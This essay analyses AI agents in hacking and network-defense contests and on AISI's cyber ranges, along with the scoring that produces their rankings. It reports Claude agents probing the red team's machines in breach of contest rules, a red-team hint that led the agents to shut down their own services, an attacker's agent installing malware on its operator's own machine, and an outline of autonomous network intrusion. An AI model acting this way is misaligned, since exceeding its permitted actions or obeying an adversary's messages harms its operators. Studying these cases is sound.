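A person watching the animation sees each picture replace the last, but a language model may receive every picture as new text. A screen of 24 lines of 80 characters that changes ten times a second produces more than a million characters a minute, about as much as two novels. The fish animation filled Claude's context window almost immediately. The software then automatically passed a summary of the contents to a new instance, and the task of logging on to a server was lost.

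Lucas said both that Claude had no idea what to do about the fish and that it got amnesia. The software could reduce amnesia by cutting off very long output or keeping the current goal somewhere the fish couldn't displace it, but neither change would help if Claude didn't know what to do. A model trained on large amounts of technical writing has surely come across Control+C, so forgetting seems the more likely cause. The tool may also have had no way to send a keystroke while a program was still running.

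Mayhem's reversed traffic records were a similar problem. In both cases, the machine could not handle a small oddity that people could work around at once. One of Mayhem's builders fixed its problem in a night, and a limit on output would probably have dealt with the fish. But programmers can only guard against problems they have thought of, and people who attack networks for a living are good at finding others.

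### Philosophy instead of work

The other failure happened at the qualifier. After many rounds of summarizing, Claude stopped defending the network and produced what Anthropic called "quasi-philosophical rumination". Anthropic wrote that it still did not entirely understand why.

The summaries themselves may have been the cause. A general remark, such as "security is a continuous process", can remain through any number of summaries, while the name of a badly configured file is easily lost. After enough handovers, a new instance could start with a page of general remarks and hardly any tasks. Because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they start from, the new instance would then write more general remarks.

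Anthropic compared the episode with one in which Claude had an "identity crisis" while running a small business for about a month, and another in which two instances of Claude drifted into spiritual language during long conversations. The same explanation partly fits these cases, since in all of them the model was reading a lot of its own writing. The outdated tool could have made things worse at the qualifier. If commands often failed, Claude would have received less concrete information from the network to replace what the summaries lost.

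*Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (Lucas, 2025) described Claude as "devolving into security philosophy when overwhelmed", which suggests that workload was the trigger. If so, giving each agent fewer tasks would help more than improving the summaries, and a team of 30 agents might avoid the problem because each agent has less to do. Anthropic could separate the effects of workload and handovers by running the same workload with and without the handovers.

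In 2025, Anthropic expected memory to remain an obstacle to fully automatic network defense. A defender has to keep working until the contest ends, while an agent solving a puzzle can stop once it has the flag.

### More answers than everyone else combined

Qweary believed that the agents at the 2026 regional submitted more responses to injects than all the student teams combined. The orange team, the volunteers who play a company's customers and employees, judged over half of those responses to be nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

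Unless Qweary's estimate is wrong, the agents must have answered many of the injects several times, because every team received the same ones. If there were 40 injects and the agents answered each one once, the eight student teams would have matched their total by answering just five each. Teams good enough for a regional final surely answered more than an eighth of their injects. Parallel agents could easily have submitted duplicates if they picked up the same task without coordinating.

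So the agents did not necessarily fail over half of the injects. Three agents might have answered the same request, two of them badly, and the score would depend on which answer the judges counted. Conflicting answers would still be a serious fault in a real company, where someone would have to read all three and work out which to believe.

The agents must have earned a lot of points for their inject answers, because they finished fifth of nine even though, according to Qweary, they did worse than most student teams both at keeping services running and at avoiding deductions for break-ins. Services had been Claude's strength a year earlier, if Anthropic's account is right. The attackers may have been tougher in 2026, or the agents may have spent too much of their effort on writing.

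### A letter to the red team

On the second day of the 2026 regional, an inject required each team to print a message on its thermal printer. The agents didn't have one, so they used an ordinary printer. They wrote to the red team, "I do not sleep. I do not take breaks." They also claimed not to forget, though at least the previous year's team did. They listed achievements including seven incident reports and finding the machine the attackers used to control their break-ins, but Qweary wrote that they had identified the wrong machine.

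The attackers and organizers loved the letter, but it would have broken the national rules, which forbid teams to initiate contact with the red team during live play. Regions can vary those rules, and Qweary doesn't mention a penalty.

The letter led to a direct message channel between the two sides, which the attackers used to tell the agents that they had identified the wrong machine and to hint that some of the agents' own services and files were not to be trusted. Around the same time, another attacker knocked out the agents' router. When it came back, the agents began restoring their services, then started switching them off again. Qweary thought the agents now believed that the red team had compromised those services and were trying to clean them. The agents eventually corrected themselves, but lost a lot of time, and many services recovered slowly.

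A language model receives its instructions, the output of its commands and messages from other people as text in one context window. Developers can label these differently and train the model to treat some as less reliable, but the model still has to assess each message, and here it apparently gave too much weight to a hint from an opponent. The hint was hard to handle correctly because the attackers had broken into parts of the network, so the agents could not safely ignore it. They should have checked each suspicious service and left the rest running.

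Under NECCDL's weights, a team that switches off every service for one hour of a 16-hour contest loses about 3 of its 100 possible points, and more if it also misses injects in that hour. The loss is small, but the attackers caused it just by sending a message.

Qweary's explanation is based mainly on timing. The outage alone might have confused the agents, since a network that has just lost its router can look as if an intruder has damaged it. Anthropic could check this in the agents' logs. In its account of the 2025 contests, Anthropic had said it entered partly because attackers could adapt to Claude's weaknesses, and this incident was a good example of that.

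### Probing the attackers

The agents also began scanning and probing the red team's attack machines. Qweary reported this, and the organizers spoke to the AI team about the rules, but the team stayed in the contest.

Under NCCDC's national rules, an attack leads to immediate disqualification, and a team that is unsure whether an action counts as one must ask the organizers first. Local rules may have allowed a warning. If they didn't, a student team that did the same might have been disqualified, so the agents' fifth place depended partly on the organizers' leniency. Leniency made sense in an experiment, where an early disqualification would have prevented the organizers from collecting most of the data.

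The agents may have broken the rule because their instructions didn't include it or a summary dropped it. They may also have known the rule and decided that scanning was a form of defense. The last possibility would be the most worrying because better memory would not fix it.

### Unequal conditions

The agents and the students never competed on quite the same terms:

| Contest | What helped the agents | What hurt the agents |
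|---|---|---|
| 2025 qualifier | Attackers targeted them less aggressively than the students | An outdated tool for running commands |
| 2025 regional | No physical devices to defend, such as security cameras | No access to graphical programs |
| 2026 regional | 30–40 agents against about six students per team; unlimited use of Claude; fewer devices to defend; a warning for the rule breach | Attackers with AI tools; no thermal printer for the printing inject |
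| 2026 national final | Up to 32 agents against eight students | Two experienced attackers, also using Claude, who concentrated on them |

The 2025 qualifier is the weakest of the four results because the red team attacked Claude less heavily than the other teams. Keeping intruders out is a large part of what the contest is supposed to measure, and Claude might have finished much lower than tenth under an equal attack.

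The effect of the missing devices is harder to assess. At the 2026 regional, the agents had no camera, thermal printer or control panel. The panel simulated a hydroelectric plant, and the red team spent part of the second day setting off its lights and sirens. Some student teams unplugged their panels and accepted the loss of points. The agents avoided both the distraction and the extra target, but they may also have missed points, depending on how the organizers scored equipment that a team didn't have. Anthropic counted the missing devices in 2025 as an advantage for Claude.

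Claude also benefited from having 32 agents against eight students, but less than it might seem, because the agents were copies of the same model with much the same gaps in their knowledge. A problem that stops one will probably stop the other 31. Eight students know different things, so one of them will probably recognize a problem that baffles the others.

At the 2026 regional, Anthropic gave each student team $100 worth of Claude usage, so some of the agents' human opponents were also using AI, on a small budget. For the national final, NCCDC's rules ban paid online resources and team-written tools that rely on outside cloud services. Claude normally runs on outside servers, so the organizers presumably made an exception for Anthropic's team.

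The attackers had AI at both 2026 contests. At the regional, Anthropic paid for some of their Claude usage after Qweary argued that the experiment would otherwise be lopsided. At the national final, David Cowen and Evan Anderson used Claude Code to attack the team of agents. Claude was therefore on both sides, but the attackers' agents had two experienced people to choose their tasks and catch their mistakes.

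The attackers' agents needed human supervision. Dan Borges, who was attacking one of the student teams, noticed that one of his agents had started installing malware on his own computer to study it. The defending agents had much less human help, so similar mistakes were more likely to go uncorrected.

One of Cowen's agents broke into a machine while he was getting lunch. A blue team had installed new software on it, and the default password still worked. The Star doesn't identify the team, but it was probably the defending agents, since they were Cowen's target. Students make this mistake too, but checking new software for default passwords is simple, repetitive work that 32 agents should do well.

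The number of attackers may have mattered even more than their tools. Seven people attacked from the suite in Las Vegas. If they were the whole red team, two of them attacked the agents while the other five had ten student teams to attack. The national final may have been unfair to the agents, though the 2025 qualifier had unfairly favored them.

### Seventh of eleven

The New York Times concluded that AI agents can't yet match seasoned professionals or even the country's most promising computer science students. Six student teams finished ahead of the agents, including the winner, Dakota State.

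But the agents finished ahead of four other teams, whose students were also among the most promising in the country. At least three of those four teams had won their regions. The Rocky Mountain champion, for example, had placed first of eight. The other route to the final is a wildcard round for runners-up, whose winner also advances, according to Regis University (2026), which hosted the Rocky Mountain regional. The Times and Dakota State University omit this route and describe all ten student teams as regional winners.

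So the Times's conclusion holds for the top teams but is too broad for the students as a group. In this final, the agents placed slightly below the middle of a field made up almost entirely of champions. Two attackers concentrated on them, but the agents also outnumbered each opposing team by about four to one.

The ranking does not show how secure the agents' network was. A CCDC team can suffer several serious break-ins and still finish in the middle, so the scoring is more forgiving than the old saying Anthropic repeated, that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. The agents could also have made up for weak defense with points from injects, as they seem to have done at the regional a month earlier.

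Dakota State's students had prepared by playing in several other contests that season, one of which they won. Their captain, Malachi Reynolds, said that by the end of those contests they had "really solid team communication". The agents had much less opportunity to learn in this way. A student who leaves a default password in place at one contest will probably remember the mistake at the next, but a new instance of Claude will have that lesson only if Anthropic's staff put it into the instructions or tools, or if it survives in a summary.

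## AI agents in contests without a live opponent

The challenges in a fixed-puzzle contest don't change while an agent works on them, so it can fail and retry many times without the task getting harder. In the collegiate contests, by contrast, Claude faced attackers who adapted to what it did. Agents have generally done better in fixed-puzzle contests than in network defense, but their results in 2025 ranged from finishing in the top few percent to solving no challenges.

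### The 2025 results

The models that played in 2025 are now well behind the best ones, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

| Contest | Field | Agent | Challenges solved | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, March | 10,460 teams | Claude | 32 of 41 | 297th |
| AI vs Humans, March | 403 teams | CAI | 19 of 20 | 20th |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March | 8,129 teams | CAI | 20 of 62 | 859th |
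| PlaidCTF, April | expert level | Claude | 0 | none |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | expert level | Claude | 0 | none |
| Airbnb, June | about 180 invited teams | Claude | 15 of 30 | 39th |

Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, organized AI vs Humans with Hack The Box. It invited outside developers because a model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions it is given. On one set of practice challenges, researchers had reported a success rate of up to 40% for the model GPT-4o. Palisade's own team raised that to 92% in five weeks without changing the model (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*).

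The contest lasted 48 hours, and the agents worked autonomously. The organizers tried to choose 20 challenges so that an agent would solve about half, but four of the seven agents solved 19 and a fifth solved 18. The challenge that all of them missed was also the hardest for people, and only about 14% of human teams solved it.

The developers of CAI, the highest-placed agent, spent about 500 hours on its design. A different developer spent 17 hours on another agent, and Palisade simply gave Claude Code a prompt about solving CTF challenges. Each of the three agents solved 19 challenges. The contest was too easy to show whether the extra work had made CAI better, except perhaps at speed.

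The challenges also suited agents. They covered only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), and an agent could solve every one on its own computer. A week later, at Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to another machine. Palisade had not built its agents to do that, and its version of Claude Code solved only 5 of 62.

CAI did best of the AI agents there, solving 20 challenges, but its final rank of 859th is misleading. Its makers reported that they stopped it after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. Thousands of human teams kept playing for days, so we can't tell from the final rank whether CAI had run out of challenges it could solve.

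Petrov and Volkov estimated from this contest that agents had an even chance of solving a challenge that took the median human participant about an hour. That estimate may be too low if CAI never got to some challenges because its makers had switched it off early, since those challenges would count as failures.

Claude's entries are harder to compare because it did not always work alone. At PicoCTF, a contest for high school students, an Anthropic researcher manually copied some of the challenges into a chat window. Claude progressed much faster when it had direct access to Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools. At AI vs Humans, the researcher who launched Claude was busy moving to a new apartment during the contest, and Claude could read the challenge files and submit flags itself.

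Claude solved no challenges in either of the two expert contests, though it outscored 97% of the teams in a student contest. It made many attempts at PlaidCTF, where about 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing. Anthropic correctly expected the same result a week later at the qualifier that selects DEF CON's finalists.

### Fast starts and sudden stops

The Airbnb contest had about 180 teams of up to five people from large technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and climbed to fourth place. Over the next two days, it solved two more and dropped to 39th.

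The fast start came partly from parallel work. At AI vs Humans, Anthropic ran several copies of Claude, each on a different challenge. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes if it had started on time, and suggested that running a copy for every challenge could have been even faster.

A made-up contest shows why this produces an early lead that doesn't last. Suppose there are 30 challenges, and an agent can solve 15 of them within an hour each but can't solve the others. With 30 copies running, it has 15 flags after one hour and still has 15 at the end. Five people who each need two hours per challenge have no flags after one hour, 15 after six hours and 20 after eight.

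It is less obvious why two more days help an agent so little. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 60 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one flag. A long period without progress therefore suggests that the attempts kept failing for the same reason, or that the agent made few new attempts. Copies of one model share gaps, as in the collegiate final, so running more of them helps much less than it would if their attempts were independent.

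An agent's tools can also limit its progress. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) tested four agent designs, each with three Claude models. Agents that could plan over a long period and interact freely with other programs did best, while those with a fixed or restricted set of tools tended to stall early. With a weak model, however, all four designs did about equally badly.

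Agents sometimes stop because of their operators. CAI's makers paused it in several contests, and developers often limit how much computing an agent may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that raising such limits changes how difficult a task an agent can solve, and concluded that evaluations need to account for this. Some agents that seemed to have reached the limit of their ability in 2025 may only have used up their allotted computing.

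### Do newer agents still stop?

Include Security reported that 16 teams solved every challenge at BSidesSF in 2026, whereas only the winning team had come close a year earlier. At least 25 teams solved even the hardest challenge. The top ten teams had automated the whole process with software that watched the contest website for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted the flags, often within minutes of release.

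The winning team ran several models in parallel. GPT-5.4-mini, a small, fast model, solved the easiest challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 worked longer on the difficult ones. Another model coordinated the agents and, when one got stuck, sent it a new prompt with any useful findings from the others. This setup addresses both weaknesses that made 2025 agents stop, because different models have different gaps and a new prompt can keep an agent from repeating a failed idea.

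BSidesSF was an easy-to-medium contest, and agents did not solve every challenge in harder ones. Tang and colleagues at William & Mary and IBM ran their agents during a 24-hour campus contest with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points in total. Most of the challenges were at university level, and two or three were close to DEF CON's level. The best agent scored 4,900 points, which was enough for second place among the human teams but more than a third short of the total. Its use of the model cost $96.32.

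That second place is less impressive because it belongs to the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, and a team that had to choose one in advance might have picked a worse one. The opposition was also inexperienced. Of the 41 contestants in the study, 36 had played in four or fewer contests before, including 17 who had never played in one. Many of them did have an AI assistant, but the researchers found that people often gave it poor instructions or left out important details. The autonomous agents avoided this problem because they wrote their own prompts.

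Tang and colleagues also found that agents and people had trouble with different challenges. Agents struggled with some challenges that people could manage, which required a lot of interaction with a running system, but solved others that most people could not. In 2025, by contrast, Claude usually struggled with the same challenges as everyone else. If agents and people do tend to fail at different challenges, a human teammate could help solve those an agent cannot.

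An agent did worse against stronger opponents at Codegate, an international contest in Seoul. It came 18th in the general division of the July 2026 final, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). This was the first time an "AI hacker" had played in a Korean final. The online qualifier had drawn 3,333 people from 88 countries. 유 took the result as a sign that AI could not yet match human strategy and judgment on complex problems.

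But the same article says that combining several AI models was decisive for winning the contest, so the agent was probably competing against people who had agents of their own. Its 18th place suggests that full autonomy was a disadvantage there, but not that people without AI would have beaten it.

Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told Include Security that the best contests still had challenges that agents struggled with. Some required guesswork and had few similar examples to learn from. Others involved the internals of badly documented software, especially where the documentation contradicted the code. Such challenges are becoming rarer, however. At hxp, another very hard contest, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges by themselves in December 2025.

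Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of OpenAI's newer models on 226 difficult challenges built around real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed to solve most of them. Agents can now complete contests they could not solve in 2025, so organizers need much harder challenges to measure the limits of the newest ones.

### The claim that puzzle contests are solved

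Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes CAI, argues that fixed-puzzle contests no longer measure security skill. In *The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag (CTF)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues call these contests "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". They recommend attack-defense contests instead, which they say test adaptive reasoning and resilience, abilities that "remain uniquely human, for now".

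The evidence is CAI's record in five contests in 2025. CAI often took an early lead, but it never solved every challenge. It missed one of 20 at AI vs Humans and two of 34 at the security company Dragos's contest on industrial control systems. At Pointer Overflow, a two-month contest, it missed more than a quarter of the challenges. It had joined on day 51 and solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours.

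In the Dragos contest, CAI was the first team to reach 10,000 points, about ten minutes before the fastest human team, and it was in first place after seven hours. It stopped making progress after about 20 hours. Its makers paused it at 24 hours, and it finished sixth. CAI failed to solve two challenges, one of which no team solved. The other was worth 1,000 points, exactly the margin by which three of the teams that passed CAI finished ahead of it.

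CAI placed first among the AI teams at NeuroGrid, capturing 41 of 45 flags and earning $50,000, but a human-only team in the same event solved every challenge, according to Hack The Box's figures. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that human teams needed more than 24 hours to reach a score that CAI reached in 64 minutes, and conclude that agents are 20 times as fast. But elsewhere in the same paper, the competitor that needed 24 hours is another AI entrant, so the comparison is not evidence of how fast people are.

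It is also unclear how autonomous CAI was. The paper describes it as autonomous but adds that people can direct it remotely, without reporting how often they did so in each contest.

The company sells subscriptions to CAI, so it has a commercial interest in these claims. The paper advertises a way to cut the cost of a billion tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) from $5,940 to $119 by using the company's own model most of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only occasionally. The calculation treats the company's model as practically free because subscribers get unlimited use of it.

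The claim was too strong for 2025, and the paper's passage on "the last 5% problem", the few challenges that CAI could not automate, is a partial admission of this. The claim became much more accurate within months, though it still does not hold for the hardest contests. At BSidesSF, 16 teams solved every challenge and only speed separated them. A ranking like that mostly measures who has the best agents and enough money to run them.

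### Agents attacking and defending at once

The company also argues that attack-defense contests test something agents lack. Its best evidence comes from its 23 fifteen-minute matches between teams of Claude agents.

Only one agent in the 23 matches took full control of its rival's machine. It found that anyone could download files from the machine without a password. One file was a record of previously typed commands, and it contained a database password. The agent tried that password on the machine's remote login, and it worked. The agent then found that ordinary users could run the programming language Python with an administrator's powers, and it used Python to take full control.

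Good defense required similar care. In another match, the defending agent found a service that started a program in debugging mode, which would have let a visitor run commands on the machine. The agent saved a copy of the startup script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service. The program still worked normally, so the team lost no points for availability.

Balassone and colleagues counted how often teams achieved each goal across the 46 performances. They used Fisher's exact test to compare the defensive results with the break-in rate. The test gives the probability (p) of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

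| Result | Teams | Rate | Compared with break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the rival's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | |
| Patched at least one vulnerability | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | p = 0.0193 |
| Patched and kept the machine fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | p = 0.8127 |
| Patched, stayed available and kept the attacker out | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | p = 0.2057 |

Agents patched vulnerabilities significantly more often than they broke in. That advantage disappeared when a patch counted only if the machine stayed fully available. The researchers presented their results as a challenge to the common view that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

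The first result is probably real but a little weaker than the paper suggests. The paper treats the 46 performances as independent and states that a paired analysis could only strengthen the finding. But the two teams in each match defended the same machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both teams patched something or neither did. A paired test on the published results, which counts each match once, gives a p-value of about 0.03.

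The other results do not show that attack and defense were equally difficult. With so few matches, the true difference between the rate of break-ins and the rate of patches that kept the machine available could be anywhere from about 14 percentage points in favor of defense to 22 in favor of attack. Defenders started with full administrator access to their machines, while attackers received only an address. Fifteen minutes may also have been too short for attacks with several steps.

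The larger problem is that no human teams played. Agents were bad at both attack and defense in 2025, but people might also have struggled to break in or write a safe patch in 15 minutes. The matches therefore don't establish that attack-defense contests test anything uniquely human. Contests that included people are better evidence. Mayhem finished last in one in 2016, and Claude came seventh of eleven in a defense-only contest in 2026, ahead of four student teams.

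The researchers also sometimes had to step in when agents lost focus or could not make a connection work, so the agents were not fully autonomous. The company published these unflattering details about its own product, including a break-in rate of only 28.3%, which makes the numbers more believable than its claims about human abilities. But the numbers describe a model from May 2025, and agents improved a great deal over the following 18 months.

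### The UK's hardest test network

By late 2026, OpenAI's models could break into a carefully secured company network without human help. AISI tests this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, had about 20 machines and required 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

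The earlier ranges were poorly defended, and their designers had deliberately left a way in. AISI and the security company SpecterOps then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, without planting a way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems each have their own user accounts and administrators. The company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and its administrators must use a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work. An agent starts with a Kali Linux machine on the network but no password for any company account. It wins by obtaining the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research section's main administrator account.

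AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
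| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence of reliability. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

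Unlike the 2025 agents that stopped early, the models typically ran for most of a day or longer, and they had to invent new techniques. AISI reported that they formed hypotheses about how the secured services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

However, Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that Zero Energy ran automatic protection software on its computers but had no security team. Neither a person nor another AI responded to the attack. In this respect, Zero Energy was more like a very large puzzle, with the password hash as its flag, than an attack-defense contest.

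Other conditions also helped the models. OpenAI's safeguards against harmful hacking were off. A Windows feature that protects stored login details was also off because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most companies rely on. A mistake in the router's settings let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines meant to block it.

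The router mistake makes the result less useful as a measure of how well the intended defenses worked. But real networks have similar mistakes, and nobody told the models about this one. In other respects, the test may have understated the danger. Zorz notes that AISI thought better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results.

A live defender would have made the task harder, but AISI did not measure by how much. In a typical run, GPT-6.2 Astra spent more than 15 hours experimenting on the company's systems, and some of its failed experiments would probably have looked suspicious to a security team. The team could have disconnected a machine or changed a password, forcing the model to find another way in. But the team would have had to notice the intrusion quickly, because the fastest run took less than an ordinary working day.

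## What a finishing place measures and what it hides

The AI Security Institute reported its Zero Energy results as the number of runs in which each model succeeded. A contest between teams usually ends in a ranking instead. Organizers record what each team did, convert the records into points using weights they choose, then rank the teams and break any ties. Each step discards information that a reader would need to judge a machine's ability.

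### Weights

In the 2018 DEF CON final, teams scored for attack, for defense and for "king of the hill," in which they competed to do best on a shared challenge. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) gives these scores for the top two teams:

| Team | Attack | Defense | King of the hill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFKOR00T | 400 | 377 | 164 | 940 |
| PPP | 314 | 400 | 200 | 914 |

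PPP was better in two of the three categories but lost by 26 points. The best team in attack and the best in defense each received 400 points, but the best in king of the hill received only 200. Weighting the categories equally would have been just as reasonable, and the same performances would then have given PPP the win by about 1,114 points to 1,104. This doesn't show that the wrong team won, because teams might have spent their time differently under those weights.

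Organizers also change their scoring weights from year to year. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which students use language models to solve hacking challenges. In 2024, challenges solved counted for 50% of the score, creativity for 30% and presentation for 20%. In 2025, the organizers swapped the weights for challenges solved and creativity. Suppose one team gets 80 out of 100 for challenges and 50 for creativity, another gets the reverse, and both get 70 for presentation. The first team wins 69 to 63 under the 2024 weights and loses 63 to 69 under the 2025 weights.

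A middling place can also hide excellent work. Mechanical Phish came third in DARPA's machine tournament. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), an article by its builders, reports that it was the best attacker and that rivals broke into fewer of its programs than of any other machine's.

### Margins

Mayhem came last in the 2016 DEF CON final with 63% of the winner's score, but it was only 1.8% behind the team in fourteenth place. In Legitimate Business Syndicate's table, 12,365 points separate Mayhem from sixth place, less than PPP's 14,664-point lead over the runner-up. That lead was 11 times the gap between fourteenth and fifteenth place, although both gaps count as one place in the ranking.

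The 63% is hard to interpret because teams probably earned points just for staying online. If the final used the tournament's formula, a team that did nothing would have scored at least 28,400. Subtracting that from both totals leaves Mayhem with 51% of PPP's score. If the idle score was really 50,000, Mayhem's share falls to 35%, and if it was above 72,047, Mayhem scored less than an idle team would have. The point gaps between teams don't have this problem, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves them unchanged.

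For the machine tournament, fuzyll's estimate of the idle score, 258,500, makes the comparison possible:

| Machine | Share of Mayhem's total | Points compared with an idle machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 100% | +11,542 |
| Xandra | 97% | +3,536 |
| Mechanical Phish | 94% | −4,048 |
| Rubeus | 93% | −6,741 |
| Galactica | 92% | −10,966 |
| Jima | 91% | −12,063 |
| Crspy | 87% | −22,252 |

All seven machines look about equally good by total score, but five of them would have scored higher by doing nothing. Only Mayhem and Xandra beat that baseline, and Xandra's gain over it was less than a third of Mayhem's.

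The idle score is an estimate. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Shellphish calculated it as 255,678 by assuming that once any machine had broken into a program, an idle machine would have stayed vulnerable in every later round. Using this score raises Xandra's gain to 44% of Mayhem's. The idle machine still finishes third, but by only 1,226 points.

### Tie-breaks and late starts

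In the AI vs Humans contest of March 2025, 19 teams solved all 20 challenges, according to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025). The agent CAI solved 19 and came 20th, the highest possible place for a team that missed a challenge. Other agents that also solved 19 finished as low as 33rd, because the organizers ranked teams with equal scores by speed.

Claude was one of those agents. It started the 48-hour contest 32 minutes late and finished 30th. Anthropic recalculated the result as if Claude had started on time and put it 22nd, first among the AI teams. A delay of about 1% of the contest had therefore lowered its rank by eight places.

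The recalculation does not quite fit the other accounts. CAI finished 20th, so Claude could not have been both 22nd and ahead of every other AI team. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) also report in *CAI* that CAI captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team, so taking 32 minutes off Claude's time would barely have been enough to pass CAI. The late start surely cost Claude several places, but the exact number is doubtful.

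CAI's makers switched it off after three hours. Stopping early could have lowered its finishing place only if it would eventually have solved the last challenge.

At BSidesSF in 2026, sixteen teams finished with the same maximum score. CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026) nevertheless gave the first team 50 rating points, the second 37.5 and the sixteenth 26.6. These ratings fit a simple formula:

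rating = *w* × (team's score ÷ winner's score + 1 ÷ place)

Here *w* is the weight of the contest, which was 25 for BSidesSF. All sixteen teams got the full 25 points for their score. The rest of each team's rating came from its place, which depended on speed. The winner's rating was almost twice that of a team that had solved the same challenges.

The same formula exaggerates gaps between teams that did not tie. In the 2016 DEF CON final, b1o0p had 87% of PPP's score, but CTFtime gave it 69% of PPP's rating points.

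A tie-break helped decide which teams Mayhem faced in that final. CTFtime's scoreboard shows three teams tied for tenth place in the qualifier, with 2,539 points each. Only !SpamAndHex, listed first of the three, reached the final, where it finished two places above Mayhem.

Speed does not always settle a tie. In the Dragos contest, CAI came sixth with 18,900 points. According to figures from its makers, Balassone and colleagues, two of the teams above it had the same score. Both had far fewer points than CAI after 24 hours, so they must have reached 18,900 later. Under the AI vs Humans rule, CAI would have come fourth.

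### Twentieth out of how many?

A percentile depends on which teams a writer counts. CAI's 20th place was in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered, but only in the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. Many people who register for a free online contest never play, and finishing ahead of them shows nothing about an agent's skill. The same problem affects other results from 2025:

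| Contest | Entrant and place | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | CAI, 20th | top 5.0% of 403 | top 12.7% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI, 859th | top 10.6% of 8,129 | top 21.5% of 3,994 |
| PicoCTF | Claude, 297th | top 2.8% of 10,460 | top 4.5% of 6,533 |

The second percentile is more informative, but it still counts teams that solved one easy challenge and left.

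Published accounts of AI vs Humans disagree about the number of teams. Petrov and Volkov counted 158 teams that solved something, 152 human and six AI. Anthropic reported 161 and CAI's developers 163. The totals may differ because some developers ran more than one agent, and each source may have counted those entries differently. If all eight AI entries count separately, the total is 160. With any of these totals, 20th place is in the top 12% or 13%. The difference between the numbers of active and registered teams is much larger.

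The number of AI entries also varies by source. Petrov and Volkov list seven agents, four of which solved 19 challenges, while Hack The Box counted eight, five of which solved 19. Anthropic placed Claude fourth among eight AI teams, but only two agents in Petrov and Volkov's list finished above 30th. The three accounts are consistent if that list omits one agent that solved 19 challenges and finished ahead of Claude.

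CAI's makers calculated percentiles from the highest rank CAI held at any point in a contest. For Cyber Apocalypse, they used 22nd place instead of its finishing place, 859th. They reported that CAI had outperformed an average of 99.04% of teams across five contests. But any team that starts quickly will have a good peak rank, whatever happens later. They gave 97.8% as the lowest of the five results, but CAI's peak at AI vs Humans was sixth among 163 teams, which means it outperformed only 96.3%.

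### Different opponents

Claude's agents came fifth of nine in the 2026 Western regional of the collegiate defense competition and seventh of eleven in the national final a month later. They finished ahead of half their opponents in the regional and 40% in the final. The lower share in the final may reflect stronger opponents, nearly all of whom had won their own regions.

The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to compare results against different opponents, gives each competitor a strength. A team of strength *a* beats a team of strength *b* with probability *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Suppose a typical regional finalist has strength 1 and a typical champion has strength 4, so the champion wins 80% of the time. A team that beats 40% of champions then has a strength of about 2.7, because 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 4) is roughly 0.4. That team should beat about 73% of regional finalists, well above the 50% the agents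 managed. On this assumption, seventh of eleven was the stronger performance.

If champions are only slightly better than other finalists, the conclusion reverses. The two rankings are not enough to settle the question because few teams, perhaps only the Western champion, played against the agents in both contests. The agents also faced different attackers, so even a good estimate of their opponents' strength would not make the results fully comparable.

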